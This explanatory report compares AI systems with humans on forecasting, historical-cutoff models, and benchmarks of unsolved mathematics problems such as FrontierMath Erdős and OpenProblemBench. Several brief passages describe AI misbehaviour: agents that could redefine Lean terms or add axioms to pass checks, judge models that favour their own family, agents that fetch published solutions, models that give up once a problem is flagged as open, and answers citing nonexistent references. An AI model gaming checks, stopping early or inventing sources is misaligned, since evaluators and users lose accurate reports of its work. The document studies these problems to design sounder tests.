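The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. In 2024 the institute collected forecasts from the public and from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

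The median public forecast at first ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model, but a year later it had dropped to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model at that point, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026.

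AI systems may have matched superforecasters by July, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would produce a result at least this far from theirs, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The test did not detect a difference, but that is weaker than evidence that there is none. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before.

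Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters and the newest models have not answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute also says that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A few months before *Not So Fast*, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave scores on market questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

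The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
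| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. Individual professionals took the top four places on the combined leaderboard, though they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

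In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his view. By late 2026, the best systems were clearly ahead of the public and roughly level with the best human forecasters.

### What an accurate forecast shows

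Forecasting questions have no answer key when they are asked, but a model can still copy other forecasters. A prediction market's price combines the judgement of its traders, so a model that repeats the price will get a good Brier score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, tried to measure how much information models add to the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the amount stayed near zero and did not increase as the models grew. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters did about ten times better on the same measure.

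If this is right, the argument about answer keys partly applies to forecasting too, with the crowd's estimate in place of the key. But the preprint came out in June 2026, before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions.

Much of the systems' success may also come from reading more than people can. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on them and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning before the system produces a probability. A person could do this for one question, but hardly for hundreds. Combining several forecasts also cancels out some individual mistakes, as happened with the chess models that outplayed the people they imitated. A test that gave people and models the same articles would help show how much of the systems' success comes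 from better judgement and how much from reading more.

Forecasting questions are beyond what humans can answer only in the first sense, that nobody has recorded the answer yet. The answer becomes known when the event happens. A system that is right about elections slightly more often than the best human forecasters has a useful skill, but it has not necessarily explained anything they could not.

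### Predicting the results of studies

Predicting the outcome of an experiment is a more interesting test, since it may require understanding how some part of the world works. In 2024 a team led from University College London published BrainBench, a test in which neuroscientists and language models had to choose between the real abstract of a recent paper and a coherent version with altered findings. The models chose the real abstract 81% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

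The models therefore had some ability to identify plausible findings, but the test supplied the true result as one of two options. They didn't have to come up with the result, let alone the experiment. The papers were also already public, although the team checked for signs of memorisation and found none.

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a more demanding design. An AI system proposes scientific laws from existing papers, and a language model derives detailed predictions from each law. The model then looks for studies from the latest six months that tested those predictions. To prevent loose matches, each prediction specifies the comparison that a paper must report. For example, a paper would count as a test of the law that some technique improves machine translation only if it measured translation both with and without the technique. The team checked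 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers.

This comes closer to research because no person supplies the candidate answers. But a prediction can succeed only if some researcher has tested it, so the method is of little use for judging a strange idea that nobody has thought worth testing. A safe law can also score well without adding new knowledge. For example, many papers would confirm that "more training data improves accuracy", which researchers already know.

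### Hassabis's 1911 proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence with a much harder target. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could discover general relativity (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915.

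A colleague at the same company had argued a month earlier that language models would fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference:

- *Deduction* applies a known rule to a case, as in proving a theorem from axioms.
- *Induction* finds a rule by generalising from many cases.
- *Abduction* proposes a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

Zahavy accepts that a model could derive the consequences of general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that Einstein could not have deduced those assumptions, because they were premises, and had too little experimental data to reach them by induction. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for it. He suggests that they would need a simulated physical world to reason about.

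A 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it sounds, because the model's training data could include one of the main steps towards general relativity. By then Einstein had already published the idea that a person in a closed lift could not tell gravity from acceleration.

### Disguising the question

The easiest way to run such a test would be to instruct a modern model to ignore later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not work reliably, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Another approach, used by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues in *AInstein*, is to rewrite landmark findings as puzzles without the usual terminology, so that the model has to reconstruct the solution.

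*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a small open model from OpenAI on pairs of rival explanations from the history of science, along with two invented cases. One pair explained why distant exploding stars look unexpectedly dim, either by dark energy or by a haze of grey dust. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right in 87% of trials with the real names, but in only 48% when the researchers replaced the names, about the same as guessing.

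Relativity was the exception, because the model could recognise the theory from the form of its equations and chose correctly every time, even with the names removed. Its accuracy on the other four disguised cases was only about 35%. Disguise therefore fails for relativity, the theory Hassabis wants to use, unless the puzzle also hides the mathematics. The only secure method is to train a model that has never read the answer.

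### Language models without later knowledge

Several teams have now built such models from scratch. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, and compares it with earlier models.

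To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The table shows how often the models trained to answer questions could add something correct to the description they were given, whether or not they got the year right.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
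| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column may understate how many later events leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM could provide information about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, so it would probably also miss most of the later events that had leaked. If the corpus covered leaked events as thoroughly as earlier ones, a rate of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of later events had leaked.

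Later knowledge gets into the training text in several ways. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's mistakes, an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue that dated every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. Old books may also have modern introductions or footnotes. Recent AI programs for reading scanned pages are more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. *Talkie* can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and partly describe the United Nations.

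Teaching a model trained on old text to hold a conversation also risks introducing modern influences, because developers usually use a modern model to do it. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate *talkie*'s replies, and an earlier version picked up the modern habit of answering in lists. Luo and colleagues took more care, building TypewriterLM's example answers from passages in old documents and allowing only words from the passage and a few common ones such as "the".

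Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to trying Hassabis's test with his project Machina Mirabilis, which uses text from before 1900. Its standard GPT-1900 model was trained partly on later data, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a version trained without that data. Zhang reports that Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905.

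The model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. They usually imitated the language of old physics books but showed no understanding of how the observations were related. Hla could also recognise the promising answer because he knew what physicists later discovered. A physicist in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to pick it out from the rest.

*Talkie* has also solved some simple programming problems in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its training cutoff. Levine and colleagues showed it example programs and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places, it wrote one that decoded the message, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples.

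### Whether old text is enough

These failures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, because the historical models are much less capable. On the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice exam in school science, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and *talkie* 35.6%, while guessing would score about 25%. A model that struggles with school science would not derive general relativity, whether or not language models are capable of abduction.

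The shortage of text is part of the reason. TypewriterLM was trained on about 54 billion tokens and *talkie* on 260 billion. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Text quality also matters. In their experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human-transcribed text, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

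The available text is also a poor match for what Einstein read. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, while Royal Society papers make up 0.13%. Both models learned almost entirely from English text, but much of the important physics of the time was in German. A fair test would need far more of the scientific literature in other languages. It might also require using practice problems to train the model to reason, as developers do with modern models, without including problems or solutions that reveal later physics.

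Simulated worlds offer a way around the shortage. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests inventing worlds with hidden laws and asking AI systems to find simple theories of them. A newly invented law cannot already be in a system's training data, and a computer can generate as much data as the system needs. Zhang describes an early attempt in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a specialised model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each one.

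### What rediscovery could prove

A model that derived general relativity from a 1911 corpus free of later text would refute the claim that language models can only rearrange answers they have read. It would also refute Zahavy's argument, at least if the model had learned from text alone. If nobody had told the model what to look for, it would also partly meet Wolf's demand for a machine that asks its own questions.

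If a model trained only on text written before general relativity derived the theory, that would not show that the model could go beyond people, because Einstein solved the same problem with the knowledge available at the time. The people who set the test also know, as Einstein did not, that the problem has a solution, roughly how long the solution is and which observations matter. Any hint they give the model, such as the thought experiment about the lift, passes on some of that hindsight. Researchers can run a similar test on recently solved mathematics problems. This test has the same limit, but it lets them use a leading model whose training ended before the solution appeared.

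*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that if AI systems could rediscover old theories but still produced no comparable new advances in physics, the obstacle might lie partly in the physics itself. The remaining theories may be too complicated to find, or impossible to test with any experiment people can carry out.

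## Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

Even when a system rediscovers an old result well, a person found that result first. A benchmark made of open problems removes that limit, but it has no answer key, so the people running it need another way to check whether a solution is right.

### Marking without an answer key

Researchers have used four methods, which run roughly from the most reliable to the least:

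- *A verifier*, which tests a proposed object, such as a polynomial.
- *A Lean proof*, which the system writes and a computer checks.
- *Expert review*, in which specialists read a proof in ordinary prose, as in First Proof. They are slow and sometimes miss errors.
- *Model judges*, other language models that read the solution and give a verdict.

The search for a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is well suited to automatic checking. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their columns. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every order divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, so a computer could never try them all. But a laptop can check a proposed grid in a few seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

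Other verifiers are weaker than Lean. For problems that require a construction that works for every whole number, Epoch AI tests the proposed method on a selection of large numbers. Passing is strong evidence that the method always works, but not proof. A verifier that checks for an object also can't accept a proof that the object doesn't exist. In Lean, a system can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a benchmark can include conjectures that turn out to be false. Lean's weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean, since a system may prove the wrong thing if someone has stated the problem incorrectly.

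Lean benchmarks also have to guard against cheating. *OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, and its agents can run any command on their own copy of Lean. An agent could therefore redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, or add the conjecture as an axiom. To prevent this, the benchmark's software takes only the text of the proof, checks it on a clean copy of Lean and confirms that the statement and definitions are unchanged.

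### Answers that models have judged

Model judges can mark almost any kind of question, so UQ, which Nie and colleagues introduced in August 2025, covers the widest range of subjects. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes. Language models then discarded questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, leaving 7,685, and people chose the final 500. Many are about mathematics or computing, but some ask for the title of a novel that the questioner half remembers, which other people, such as its author, surely know.

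A model screens each answer automatically. It guesses what question the answer was meant for and compares that with the real question, then checks the facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats each check and rejects the answer after a single unfavourable verdict. To test such screens, Nie and colleagues tried several on Humanity's Last Exam, whose answers they had. Only 40% of the answers that the most precise screen accepted were correct, and it rejected about three-quarters of the correct ones.

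On UQ, the best model passed the screen on 15% of the questions. Across the models, answers to 144 questions passed. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed ten, including six in mathematics and one about old computers. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. If the best model's passing answers were right at the same rate, it would have answered less than 2% of the questions correctly. The screens were also unreliable for ranking models, since six screens of different strength put the same models in different orders.

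OpenProblemBench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, uses stronger judges and more carefully chosen questions. It has 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, all from the research literature. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and one of the newest comes from a paper first posted in 2025. Seven models had up to 12 hours per problem without web access. Four models then reviewed each solution separately, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 14.0%. For five of the seven models, the table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

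| Model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM 5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the two OpenAI models higher than any other judge did, and scored the other three models lower than any other judge did. This looks like favouritism, and Nie and colleagues found that models tend to overrate answers from their own family. But GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been the strictest judge, and the OpenAI models' proofs may have held up better under its scrutiny. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so the 14.0% is best read as an estimate that could be several points too high or too low.

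Astra's lead is more secure, because all four judges put it first. One problem involves an estimate of a kind of disorder, which Linus Pauling devised for ice. The task is to determine whether the estimate becomes exact on networks of any size as each point gets more connections. Qwen's proof covered only networks whose size was tied to the number of connections, and Kimi's depended on a step it had not proved. Astra found a bound that doesn't depend on the network's size, and every judge accepted it.

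### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI began FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and expanded it to 50 in July. Mathematicians proposed problems that people had seriously tried to solve, and wrote or helped design a verifier for each. They also guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would have to work on it full time to have an even chance of success. For the first 14, the guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. When Epoch AI gave these problems to the leading models of the time, the models sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

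The problems fall into four tiers of significance, which Epoch AI defines by how mathematicians would react to a solution:

1. *Moderately interesting*: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
2. *Solid result*: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if it were typical of their work.
3. *Major advance*: people throughout a broad field, such as number theory, would take notice.
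4. *Breakthrough*: the solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

The first AI solution came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed the problem in a 2019 paper and failed several times to solve it. Three other models also solved it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own automatic set-up, so the result is hard to explain by people prompting the model until it hit on the answer. One reader had raised that possibility, comparing the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

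In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Brian had rated it moderately interesting, but it was only seven years old, and the tier now requires ten. Epoch AI had presented the benchmark as a way of registering in advance which problems were interesting, so that nobody could change the standard after AI solved them. Removing a problem after AI has solved it undermines that purpose, even if the new judgement is better.

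Epoch AI removed three problems for reasons unrelated to AI's success. It withdrew two because their verifiers were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. One of these was to find a way to decide whether changing a single crossing would untie a given knot, and it had been the pilot's example of a possible breakthrough. Epoch AI later dropped the third problem because it was no longer confident that any solution would be small enough for the verifier to check.

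### Deciding who solved a problem

A verifier confirms that a solution is right, but it doesn't show who had the idea. At first, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if the core ideas had unambiguously come from AI, and otherwise credited people. Two decisions in August 2026 show how hard this rule was to apply.

On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans. A team had used AI to find the polynomial of degree 23 that mathematicians had long looked for. One member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, while another said people had made some of the most important decisions. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Claude.

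Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the matrix on the social network X. According to Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, the post began with the good news that "humans have found" it, and Alpöge described the work as weekend fun with two other people "and of course claude". The team also found matrices for all the other orders up to 2,000 where none had been known. Nechita notes that the post contained more or less all the mathematics, since anyone could copy the grid of plus and minus signs and check it.

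The two teams had worked in broadly similar ways, as far as their public accounts show, but the problems got opposite labels because their members described their roles differently. On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the "human + AI" label, which it gave to several problems, including the elliptic curve of rank 30. It suggests counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. This is reasonable for measuring what people can now achieve with AI, but the autonomous solutions are better evidence of whether AI can go beyond people by itself.

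In August 2026, teams using AI solved at least three of the 50 problems: the polynomial for M23, the Hadamard matrix and the elliptic curve of rank 30. Epoch AI retires each problem after the first solution, because any later system could look up the answer, and it does not give individual systems a percentage score.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős gives each system a score. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Bloom had objected to using them as a benchmark, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For this benchmark, he chose the 68 most interesting and difficult conjectures he could find among the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom roughly estimates that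 AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They counted only complete Lean proofs or disproofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. It also solved problem 1, but they did not count this solution because it cost $405. The attempt cost more than they intended because they had set the budget before they knew Astra's prices.

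Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He dated the problem to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are such sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

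Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra's chance of success varied between problems, so a 3% score does not mean a 3% chance on each one. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to produce one proof. On 56 other problems, 172 attempts produced no complete solution.

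By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI had produced with an internal model and released that month. A quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved in about two months, so the 3% describes one model on a limited budget, not what AI could do by the end of the year.

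### Recently solved problems, with and without the web

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *OpenFrontiers* from 110 mathematical problems first solved during 2026 and 90 that were still open, each stated in Lean. They tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems and ten of the open ones, with three hours per attempt. The models worked under three conditions: without sources, with search limited to material from before the solutions appeared, and with the live web.

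Without sources, each model solved between zero and seven of the 40 problems. Most of these successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. Access to the older material did not consistently improve results. With the live web, one model solved 27 problems, but across all models, 167 of the 181 successes came after the agent had fetched a published solution. For example, none of the 28 attempts at Erdős problem 152 without the live web succeeded, while 11 of the 14 attempts with it did, each after the agent had opened a page that linked to a finished Lean proof.

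The figure of 27 does not by itself show that the model could do recent research unaided. On OpenProblemBench, by comparison, where the problems had no published solutions to find, Qwen3.8-Max solved five problems both with and without web access.

AI had supplied the key mathematics for half of the 110 solved problems, so even in the results without sources, a model from the same company might have learned something from that work. Yao and colleagues therefore also gave a stricter count that excludes such problems and any whose solution had appeared before the model's training cutoff. This changes GPT-6.1 Sol's result from seven of 40 to four of 15.

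The score also depended on how long the agents kept working. The Claude and GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes when they could end the session themselves. When the software told them how much time was left and made them continue, GPT-6.1 Sol went from two solutions to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four. A low score may therefore be partly due to the model stopping too soon. The seven models did not include GPT-6 Astra, the only model to solve any problem in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős.

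### What a success rate adds

Suppose a company announces ten new theorems. They are true however many problems its system tried, but the system is far more capable if it tried 20 than if it tried 20,000. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the usual evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance, so the failures count too. It also fixes the budget and rules out human help during the attempt. Companies often leave unclear what budget their system had and whether people helped it.

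OpenAI's October 2026 release partly addressed this complaint. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release covered 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried.

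| Problems | Number | How solutions were marked | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OEIS Open*, $50 each | 492 | Lean | 30% |
| *OEIS Open*, $200 each | 100 of the 492 | Lean | 44% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | Model judges | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | Lean for some | About 6% fully solved |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 each | 68 | Lean | 3% |

The two benchmarks that use only Lean are the most useful to compare, because they tested some of the same models. In the $200 test, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the sequence conjectures and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Neither solved any of the Erdős problems, even with a larger budget for each one. The benchmarks differed most in their problems. Google researchers had asked a model to choose sequence conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and the encyclopedia lists no publications about the sequence for almost half of them.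 Specialists had worked on most of the Erdős problems for decades.

The sequence conjectures therefore mainly test the first sense of "beyond", since many of them may be open only because hardly anyone has tried to solve them. The Erdős problems test the second, where capable people have tried and failed. In mid-2026, leading models could often solve problems of the first kind, at an average of $10 or less per solution, but seldom solved problems of the second. Part of this gap may come from Lean, where statements about whole numbers are easier to work with than most mathematics.

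A fixed set of problems also lets researchers measure progress. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind's specialised system had solved 44 of the 492 sequence conjectures and nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems. By August, Claude Opus 4.8 had solved 147 of the sequence conjectures at a similar cost per solution, using only a few ordinary tools. Each tenfold increase in the budget raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points.

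These rates are far below the scores on exams. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems, but the lack of a known answer can explain only part of that difference. The exam asks for a number or formula, while the Erdős benchmark requires a complete formal proof. A specialist had also solved every exam problem before it was set, whereas Bloom put no upper limit on difficulty. The results are therefore compatible with the defenders' claim that a model should do equally well on unanswered questions of the same kind and difficulty. But they show that the open problems mathematicians care about most are rarely of the same difficulty as exam problems, so an exam score is a poor guide to how many of them a model will solve.

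At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important problem. But this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two successes. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the average cost per solution between $3,000 and $75,000.

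### Which problems a benchmark can include

These benchmarks can only include problems whose solutions can be marked reliably. A verifier needs a definite object to check, so FrontierMath: Open Problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where mathematicians often ask whether some object exists. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at such problems. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution that the verifier could accept.

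OpenAI's October release suggests that AI's success extends beyond such problems. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. Few of those proofs would have fitted a benchmark that relies on verifiers.

Lean can handle general proofs, but the Lean version can be far longer than the written one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof took up 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that the written proof could cite but the Lean version had to prove from first principles, because nobody had yet added it to Lean's library.

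A model that found such an argument within a $300 budget would probably run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and so score nothing. Only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof at first. The 3% on FrontierMath Erdős therefore probably understates how often Astra can find the mathematics. Grading written proofs instead would avoid this problem but let in more mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the release.

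Like an exam, a benchmark of open problems also becomes less useful when models have seen its answers, but these answers do not exist until someone solves a problem, and they then spread quickly. Every model that Epoch AI had tested by late October had a training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For later models, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before each model's cutoff and compare all models on those that remain.

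This keeps the comparison fair but makes the test steadily harder, because the problems that drop out tend to be easier. A new model could be much better than Astra and still get a similar percentage. Astra would score zero on the 51 problems unsolved at the end of October.

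## AI solutions to long-standing open problems

A success rate gives an obscure problem the same weight as a famous one. It therefore also matters, in each case, how seriously people had tried to solve the problem, what the system did by itself, and how specialists judged its method.

### The first Erdős problems

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Epoch AI's hypergraph problem, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of problems from Bloom's website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problems as easier than they were.

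On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any person had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The website listed the problem as open only because nobody had noticed the paper.

On 4 January they got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Harmonic's AI tool Aristotle confirmed the logic of the proof. Problem 728 counts as "beyond" in the first sense, since no one had recorded an answer, but there is no sign that many people had looked for one.

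Overlooked papers were common. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that the website listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Bloom had hoped for something like this when he started the list, expecting modern techniques to clear up many of the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would show the limits of mathematicians' knowledge.

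Barreto and Price had a more significant result by May, on problem 1196, which concerns how large a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Their co-authors included Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, both accomplished number theorists.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2*n* pairs. You can get more pairs by choosing a longer distance that occurs more often in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance equals one.

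| Distance in the grid | Neighbours of each point at that distance |
|---|---|
| √5 | 8 |
| √65 = √(5 × 13) | 16 |
| √1,105 = √(5 × 13 × 17) | 32 |

The points at distance √5, for example, are one step away in one direction and two in the other, since 1² + 2² = 5. Each extra prime that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, so the distances get longer and the grid needs many more points to contain them. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n* to the power 0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, and mathematicians generally believed him.

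On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), its arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, so the number of neighbours per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of *n*.

The idea starts from the reason for the doubling. If you allow numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, then 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). 13 and 17 also factor this way. Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a step of the required length, so three primes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 steps. Each can be turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which makes 32.

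Algebraic number theory studies larger number systems in which a single prime can split into many such pairs. In a suitable system of size *d*, one prime supplies *d* pairs and so about 2^*d* choices, without needing larger primes. The points of such a system lie in a space of many dimensions, and the construction projects them onto the plane. Crucially, the number of points, *n*, also grows only exponentially with *d*. With 1,000^*d* points, for instance, 2^*d* steps per point would be about *n*^0.1, because 1,000 is close to 2^10. The hard part is showing that suitable systems exist for larger and larger *d*. Number theorists had the tools for this, but nobody had successfully applied them to Erdős's problem.

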